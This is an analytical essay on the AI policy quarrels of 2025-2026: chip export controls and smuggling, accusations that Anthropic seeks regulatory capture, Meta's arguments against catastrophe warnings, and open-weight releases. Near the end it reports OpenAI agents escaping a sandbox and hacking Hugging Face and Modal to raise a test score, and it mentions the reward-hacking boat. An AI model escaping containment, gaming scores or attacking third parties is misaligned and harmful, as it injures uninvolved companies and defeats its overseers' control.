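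An Nvidia spokesperson responded that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travel this way. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic stood by its filing. Its spokesperson said that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

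Both stories were true, although Nvidia had suggested that Anthropic made them up. But they had little to do with AI chips, so Anthropic was wrong to offer them as examples of people evading the controls on those chips. The woman with the false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones from Macau into mainland China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The processors were for ordinary desktop computers. In April 2023 Hong Kong Customs stopped a car that held 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards, and valued the whole load at about 600,000 Hong Kong dollars. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* suggested that the cards might be about ten years old.

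Anthropic's full filing, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), contained larger cases, which Nvidia's statement did not address. Singaporean prosecutors alleged that local firms had been part of a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said were bound for DeepSeek. This is much better evidence. Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that sent China 53,000 banned chips. That case is less impressive than it sounds, because the chips were worth $12 million, or about $230 each. An H100 costs about a hundred times as much, so these can hardly have been leading AI chips.

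Later events supported Anthropic on the main point. By May 2026 it could cite federal charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, for diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At the price Anthropic had used, that sum would buy only about 100,000 H100s. Amodei had argued in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a "country of geniuses" needs millions of chips. By his own account, then, smuggling helps Chinese developers keep up today but would not supply enough chips for the scale he fears most.

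### Chips and nuclear weapons

Amodei made his best-known comparison at Davos on 20 January 2026. "I think this is crazy," he told Bloomberg about chip sales to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." In the essay he published that month, he wrote that selling chips to China so that the world runs on American technology was like arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

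In April, Patel put the Boeing version of the analogy to Huang, who called it "lunacy". Patel tried a milder one, comparing computing power to enriched uranium, which can be used for good or ill but which a country doesn't send abroad. Huang called that "a lousy analogy". When Patel raised it again, Huang said, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." He also objected that the same reasoning would apply to memory chips or even electricity, and said that frightening Americans with talk of nuclear bombs would make them hate AI.

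The comparison is partly right, because in both cases a government that wants a dangerous capability needs an input that few others can supply, and the seller cannot get it back if the buyer turns hostile. If Amodei's forecast is correct, advanced AI might also matter as much as nuclear weapons do.

But most H200s in China would presumably do ordinary commercial work, whereas a warhead has only one use. It would also take an enormous number of chips to build the kind of AI Amodei has in mind, while a single warhead can destroy a city. Limiting the quantity sold therefore makes sense for chips in a way that it would not for warheads, and the January rule includes such a limit. Chips go out of date within years, so a chip sold today could affect the outcome only if the decisive period is close. The analogy therefore depends on Amodei being right about the timing. North Korea is also an odd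 example, because it built its own nuclear weapons despite long efforts to stop it.

Patel's comparison of chips to uranium is closer to the truth, though it does not support a complete ban. Countries sell each other low-enriched uranium for power stations, under licence and with inspections. A similar arrangement for chips would look something like the conditions on H200 sales. However, inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, while it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a shopping assistant or a weapon. Huang's objection that China can make the chips itself holds only if Chinese factories can make enough of them.

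### Whether the ban protects Anthropic

Huang told Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "all for the benefit of one company". He was answering questions about Anthropic's Mythos but did not name the company. The charge is plausible on its face, since some of Anthropic's rivals are Chinese.

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies would still have to build better models. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he said at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese rival when selling to businesses. If so, Anthropic currently has little to gain from weakening Chinese rivals.

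That reply is weaker than it looks, because Amodei also credits export controls with a major part of America's lead in AI. The controls may therefore be one reason Anthropic so rarely loses to Chinese firms. The company also evidently expects stiffer competition if the controls fail. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, customers around the world choose cheap Chinese models that are good enough for most purposes. A ban would therefore help Anthropic commercially even if Amodei supports it only for security reasons.

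The policy also carries some risk for Anthropic. Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips and has invested in it, had spent months lobbying for a sale that Amodei publicly called crazy.

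## The charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture, and its reply

The accusation that a chip ban protects Anthropic from competition is part of a wider charge of regulatory capture. Several critics say the company also supports AI safety laws to protect itself from competition, but they rarely explain how the laws would help it. Economists have described several ways a firm can profit from regulation, and some fit Anthropic better than others.

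### The economics behind the charge

The best-known account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, of the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought an industry would often rather have control over who could enter the market than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938. He also expected industries to seek rules against substitutes for their products, as butter producers did against margarine.

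Stigler tested his theory on trucks, which were taking business from the railways in the early 1930s. He compared the weight limits in all 48 American states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better and where the average railway haul was longer. Railways with longer hauls had less to fear from trucks, which competed poorly with trains over long distances. Together the three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. This is what one would expect if the railways had lobbied for the limits, but it does not prove that they did.

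ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of Stigler's theory. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarises it, a rule can make people safer on balance and still favour big firms. For example, large drug companies can afford the approval process for new medicines more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

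Stigler's theory is about industries, but the critics accuse a single company, which supported laws that most of its industry did not want. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs* fits the accusation better. It shows that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then charge more or produce less, and the firm may gain more from this than it spends. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), so the rule would cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue, compared with 10% for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

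The third classic source, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules win support. Yandle had worked as an economist in government, where he asked himself what industry and labour want from regulators. His answer, quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025), was "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" that threaten profits and jobs. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that the bootleggers' money alone might not have won the ban. Yandle's theory therefore predicts that a rule will do best when both moralists and profiteers support it.

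Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. In Yandle's story, the Baptists meant what they said, and a separate group, the bootleggers, profited. Anthropic could be both at once, if its leaders sincerely fear AI and its shareholders gain from the laws they propose. The other side has its own Baptists and bootleggers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips that many such models run on, would profit if that access continued.

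### The accusations of 2025

In June 2025 a reporter in Paris asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang added that Amodei thought AI was too expensive for anyone else to build. He said developers who wanted safety should work in the open rather than "in a dark room". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI. He had asked for a national transparency standard, which would apply to Anthropic too.

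Amodei answered the charge on a podcast on 30 July, calling the idea that he wanted to control the whole industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He said he got very angry when people called him a doomer. His father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next few years, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent such problems are. Nvidia responded by accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

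Huang quoted nothing to support his description, and Amodei had good reason to object to it. Nvidia's complaint about open source is stronger, because a law can burden developers of open-weight models even if none of its supporters believes that only one company should build AI.

Sacks made his accusation that October, in response to a speech by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark recalled a program that he and Amodei had studied at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to race a boat in a video game but drove in circles, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because that scored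 more points. Clark thought today's models had essentially the same fault. He described himself as an optimist about the technology who was also "deeply afraid".

Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

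Clark's speech gives Sacks a little support. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready for one. But the ideas he mentioned were mild. He told his audience to force AI companies to share data on employment, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details about models that misbehave. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would probably have asked for more expensive requirements.

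Amodei replied on 21 October, a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He did not name Sacks, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) linked the statement to him. Amodei said that he preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress, so Anthropic had backed California's SB 53. The law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He opened the statement by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits and risks. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, Vance had suggested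 eight months earlier that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Most startups build products on AI models they pay to use, and Anthropic gains when they do well. But a startup that trains its own model competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic loses a sale when a startup uses a free open-weight model instead of Claude. The exemption matters more to these companies. Stigler would not have taken it as proof of generosity, though, because he thought politics gave small firms more influence than they have in a free market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. California's legislators might well have spared small AI companies unprompted. Amodei was also thinking about appearances when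 he told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, in discussing the same law, that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors "or even just be accused" of it.

In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied to him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The Decoder noted that he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta. In October 2023 he had already accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist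 says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Since the exchange with Murphy, he has said that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

Some security specialists also criticised the hacking report. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, technical traces that would help other companies recognise the attackers. The complaint was fair, because outsiders could not check much of what Anthropic said. But the report could still be true, and its thin evidence does little to show that Anthropic planned to eliminate open models.

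### Open models and Gavin Baker's story

The quarrel over open models became more serious in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, asked Washington in an open letter not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei had called for the government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests.

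Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford such tests, and that a startup with ten employees could not comply. He compared Amodei to a maker of brand-name drugs who designs an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to pass.

Amodei replied on the company's website that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For instance, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but none for weaker ones.

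This answers the concern about Miller's startup, because ten people without a large budget cannot train a model near the frontier and would never have to take the tests. The case of a well-funded open-weight developer is harder to answer. Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk because their developers lose control of them, so these models could fail more often than closed ones even if the same test applies to everyone. That might be the right result if open models are more dangerous, but Anthropic would still benefit from it.

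In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to be perhaps "the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign that Amodei wanted Anthropic and the US government alone to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the reported remark "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied it himself.

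Baker soon thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and believed them because they matched Amodei's public messaging. Baker seems to have dropped the quotation while still holding to his conclusion. His story was hearsay from the start, and it is no better as evidence than Huang's description, a year earlier, of Amodei's beliefs.

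Amodei replied to Baker in a post on X on 15 August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 exempts small companies, as did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Anthropic had mixed feelings about. Anthropic also wanted the federal government to test frontier models more strictly than less advanced ones. Amodei supported pacing, but wanted it to hold back only the best models so that competitors could catch up. He wrote that such a policy "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and benefits their challengers, including open-weight developers.

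Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation. He thought that publishing a model's weights does not help much, because people still need chips to run it. In the same exchange, he denied that his warnings had turned the public against AI and blamed what he called a "crisis of trust" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

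Amodei's argument is sound for companies well behind the frontier. It is weaker for a company that has nearly caught up, because that company will come under the same rules as Anthropic if it succeeds. By then it will have spent so much on training that the cost of the tests should hardly matter. But a delay might matter a great deal if the company has only one model to sell and Anthropic already has several on the market.

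### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

Sacks focused on delay in his reply. He said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driving licences and that many Americans associate with long waits. He wrote that any such agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and that China would not accept the same constraints. He also said that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize".

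A queue would delay Anthropic's own models too, so this objection is compatible with the charge of capture only if the delay would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory. Sacks did not show that it would. Google and OpenAI would wait in the same queue, and companies behind the frontier would face a lighter test or none.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, thought that Sacks exaggerated the harm. He borrowed a joke from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn admitted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but said the public is better off with food safety laws. The comparison counters the idea that all regulation kills competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier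 AI, which has so few companies that losing one would matter.

Sacks's worry about central power is his better point. Whoever can block a model's release has great influence over AI companies and may use it to reward friends. Amodei had already argued in his post to Baker that fair institutions can spread power rather than concentrate it. He compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. That is true of good courts, but an AI agency may not be as independent as they are.

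Amodei also supported Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA relies on fees from the firms it oversees, and people from the industry sit on its board. Stigler's followers would be especially suspicious of this arrangement, because the regulated companies would already have influence inside the regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and an AI version would need a similar supervisor to be trustworthy.

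### Intent, effect and truth

Anthropic's critics tend to treat three claims as one: that the company intends to shut out its rivals, that the rules it supports would shut them out whatever it intends, and that its warnings are false. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent, but none of the accusers has produced any. The next best evidence is how Anthropic responds to policies that would protect its business but do little for safety. One such policy came up in July, when some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US businesses using Chinese models, which would have removed cheap competition for Claude. Amodei opposed it, saying that criminals would ignore it and that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". This counts slightly in his favour.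 Most of the industry was already fighting restrictions, so he risked little by opposing the ban, and the chip controls he supports hamper some of the same Chinese competitors.

A comparison with OpenAI also weakens a purely commercial explanation. Both companies sell access to closed models and stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. Yet according to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill than Anthropic did. If commercial interest alone determined their positions, they would probably have backed the same version.

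Trying to control the regulator would also be a strange risk for Anthropic to take. Trump said that "leftwing nut jobs" ran the company, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", according to Fortune (2026). In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. A company with these enemies would be an obvious target for any agency that could block releases. Anthropic may expect a friendlier government one day. By August Amodei was already "very supportive" of the administration's reported plans for testing models before release.

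Angelo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." The warnings do not seem to have done Anthropic much harm either, since its revenue in August was running at more than seven times the pace of late 2025. That growth shows that customers tolerate the warnings, but it doesn't indicate why Amodei makes them.

Motives are irrelevant to the claim about effects. To test it, a researcher would compare what the rules cost companies of different sizes, and count the new developers and the models they release before and after a law takes effect. A researcher could also compare states with different laws, as Stigler did in his study of trucks. If Amodei is right that the cost of computing concentrates the industry anyway, a small number of surviving companies would not prove that regulation had removed the rest.

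The best evidence on whether Anthropic's warnings are false comes from companies that would rather have nothing to report. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and that it rated an unreleased model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. These disclosures make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warnings about hacking and loss of control as inventions, but they do not confirm what Amodei has said about biological weapons or jobs. He has retreated somewhat on jobs. Ma notes that he now describes AI as multiplying output rather than destroying jobs, and that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

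## Meta's case against warnings of AI catastrophe

Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg have both objected to presenting AI mainly as a threat of catastrophe, which critics call "doom framing", but they disagree about what AI can do. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks today's models are too limited to be that dangerous. Zuckerberg expects AI to exceed human abilities within a few years, and he is spending a great deal of Meta's money on the kind of models LeCun considers too limited. He worries mainly that too few people will control such AI.

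LeCun no longer speaks for Meta. Smith (2025) reported that within a month of announcing his departure, LeCun was seeking investors for a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. As he was leaving, he admitted that Meta had published misleading test results for its Llama 4 model, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

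### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun's doubts are about large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he told Manyika, a Google executive, that predicting words works because their number is limited and a model can give each one a probability. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable. He thinks a machine that understands the physical world would have to ignore those details, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

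He also thinks language models lack a "world model", which would predict the results of an action. People use theirs to plan in new situations, by imagining several actions and comparing the results. In his view, a language model needs training for every situation it may face. Developers pay experts to write more example answers, but there are always unusual questions that nobody covered, and when asked one of these, a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

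A machine with these weaknesses could hardly outwit humanity. In October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

LeCun cannot justify having no concerns by pointing to the limits of language models, though, because he also has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. His own company is trying to build the world model that he says language models lack. As he describes it, a machine with a world model could search for actions that would achieve a goal someone sets. The boat in Clark's speech, which drove in circles because that scored more points, is a small example of how such a search can go wrong. Designers can forbid only the outcomes they think of in advance. To justify having no concerns, LeCun also needs to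 show that people will control these machines.

His theory also allows for some present dangers. He told Manyika that when a model's output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it, so the model can improve without a human grading it. Much of hacking can be checked the same way, since an attack either gets into the system or fails. A language model could therefore be very good at breaking into computers even if it is bad at planning in the physical world.

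LeCun has a commercial interest in this dispute too, because his company, AMI Labs, will raise money more easily if investors think language models are a dead end. But he worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models succeeded, so he probably did not adopt that view to suit the company.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg's argument started as a defence of open-source AI. In a 2024 blog post, he wrote that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025). He said Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because, unlike closed developers, it did not depend on selling access to them. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he promised a personal superintelligence for everyone and accused others in the industry of wanting to automate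 all valuable work and leave humanity "on a dole of its output".

Zuckerberg made the case in full on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He argued that people want different things, so no single AI could be good to all of them, however carefully its makers designed it. He would rather give everyone a powerful AI and let competing interests restrain each other, as they do in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win in court even when he was wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems.

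Zuckerberg's claim is less reassuring than LeCun's, because he accepts that AI could endanger humanity. He worries about AI systems that improve themselves, and suggests that one might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals.

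Zuckerberg wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He also wrote in his essay that any laboratory that holds back from self-improving AI will fall behind, so Meta has to do enough of it to stay competitive. This reasoning answers his own question, because someone who fears AI can give the same reason for building it, that others will do so anyway.

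He is also closer to Amodei on policy than his tone suggests. He wants AI developers to give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers, so that officials can fix important systems before the public release. He accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" with the newest models. On chips, he sides with Amodei against Huang, saying export controls have slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. He disagrees with Amodei about mandatory review before release because he thinks delaying American models "even by a month" could cost the country its lead. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as being "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others discuss.

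### Where the balance could fail

The example of the lawyers works because a court makes them take turns and a judge decides who wins. Biological attack and defence are not balanced in this way because, as Amodei noted, the defence can take years. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials and approving new medicines faster. He adds that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, and that society should adjust if harmful examples start to appear. The largest gap in his case is probably this reliance on waiting for examples, which is reasonable with most products but not with engineered pandemics, because the first one could kill millions of people.

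Giving everyone the same model also does not give them the same power, because a person who can run a million copies can do far more than a person who can run one. Zuckerberg relies on this when he says that police and armies will stay ahead of criminals by having more computing power. He plans to give Meta's users a free allowance and sell the rest through a kind of auction. That may be a fair way to price it, but the balance of power would still depend on money.

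His argument that the agents will be trustworthy is rather hasty. He says people will not hand their private affairs to an agent they distrust, so by the time billions of people use one, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning it with its users. But people will base their trust on what they have seen an agent do, such as booking a table or sorting email. They will have seen very little of how it behaves when nobody is watching or when it becomes much more capable.

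Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg has proposed two safeguards. He says Meta will build a private mode in which even the company cannot read what a user tells an agent, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety rules for new models. The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, since he controls most of the shareholders' votes and can choose the directors.

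### What Meta has released

Meta has only partly followed its own argument for open models. The July 2025 letter warned that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, but did not make its weights public, as *Life After Llama* describes.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety as the reason for keeping the model closed. He told Bloomberg that early in training it "triggered some high risk areas", particularly around biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. He said rival laboratories were having the same problem. If he meant it, Meta's own staff found one of the standard catastrophe warnings credible enough to change the company's most famous policy. A sceptic could reply that Meta had commercial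 reasons to keep the model closed and used safety as a respectable excuse. Critics accuse Anthropic of the same thing, and Meta has not given outsiders much more evidence of its motives than Anthropic has.

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August, the day of the essay, with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, is small enough for a personal computer, and has a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its licence restricts some commercial use.

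Meta gave this model additional safety training and said it met the company's thresholds for release. However, anyone with a model's weights can train it further, which Meta encourages, and this can weaken the safeguards. Meta therefore has to rely mostly on the tests it runs before release.

Three days before that release, Meta introduced what it called its most capable models. Customers reach them through Meta's own programming interface and its coding product, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). So in October 2026 Meta was giving away a strong model and selling access to a stronger one. That seems a sensible compromise, and it is close to Amodei's position that weaker open models are a public good and the most capable ones need more care. But the commercial reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for open release is less true now that Meta has models to sell.

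In September, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" that some laboratories train more advanced models and do not release them. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* notes that he also admitted Meta does not open everything. These statements are compatible because the public can use a closed model like Muse Spark, but not a model that stays inside the laboratory. But the owner of a closed model can change it, raise the price or cut people off, and Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 post for spreading that sort of power.

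### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and the computing firm Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Chan and Ortutay reported that models from several companies, including Meta, had hacked other firms at least three times.

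The warnings had described this kind of failure, in which a developer gives an AI system an ordinary goal and the system pursues it by means the developer did not intend and cannot stop. Until 2026 the best-known examples were toy cases like the boat, but in the Hugging Face incident the victims were real companies that had nothing to do with the test.

LeCun blamed leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test their models, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's response partly supports his view. The company introduced stricter sandboxes that make it harder to reach the internet, as Kahn reported, but it also began to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely during training and tests. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked other companies, and a developer would hardly need a sandbox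 for a system it could trust.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times investigation, which found that two employees had told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time.

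If that account is right, LeCun has a point that better engineering might have prevented the break-in. But the company knew about the weakness and did not fix it. LeCun's favourite example of useful AI is automatic emergency braking in cars, which relies on the type of neural network he helped to invent. He told Manyika he was proud of it, and he credits it with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. European law requires carmakers to install it, which suggests that the law could also require safety engineering from AI companies, though LeCun does not draw that conclusion.

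Zuckerberg cites the same incident in defence of open models. He writes in his essay that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to repair its vulnerabilities. That is a good reason not to ban them, but it is weaker support for his larger claim that equal access would make everyone safer. The agents got in even though Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff and easy access to every open model. A hospital or a town council would presumably have had a harder time defending itself.

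The balance Zuckerberg describes also depends on AI agents competing with one another, but they may cooperate instead. In its report on his essay, Axios mentioned AI systems "comparing notes on message boards". Personal agents that serve rival users would probably have less reason to cooperate.

The incident doesn't settle the much larger claim that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, people found out, and the victims could repair their systems. To threaten everyone, an AI would have to keep going after people noticed it and tried to stop it. It would probably also need to act on a huge scale in the physical world, where LeCun thinks language models are weakest. One break-in isn't enough to calculate how likely that is.

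OpenAI lost control during a test of hacking ability, when it had every reason to expect an attempt at hacking. That weakens the assumption that developers will automatically keep control of stronger systems, and it makes having no concern look hard to defend. LeCun could reply that engineers have always learned from accidents, and OpenAI evidently learned from this one. But learning this way works only as long as each accident is small enough to learn from, and the people who warn of extinction doubt that every AI accident will be.

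### Whether the warnings are marketing

LeCun also attributes the warnings to commercial interest. In May 2026 he advised people not to listen to chief executives about jobs, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He also said such predictions were making high school students depressed (Fortune, 2026). His explanation is plausible for some warnings. If Amodei says AI could do half of all entry-level office work, an employer may well take that as a reason to buy Claude. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was both a warning and a very good advertisement, though the company gave up some sales by holding the model back.

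The theory does not explain warnings about loss of control well. Customers are not drawn to a product because it escaped from a test and stole from a stranger, and the lapse hurt OpenAI. Kahn reported in mid-August that some of the company's largest training runs were still on hold. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including some at Meta, have also signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if the petition succeeded.

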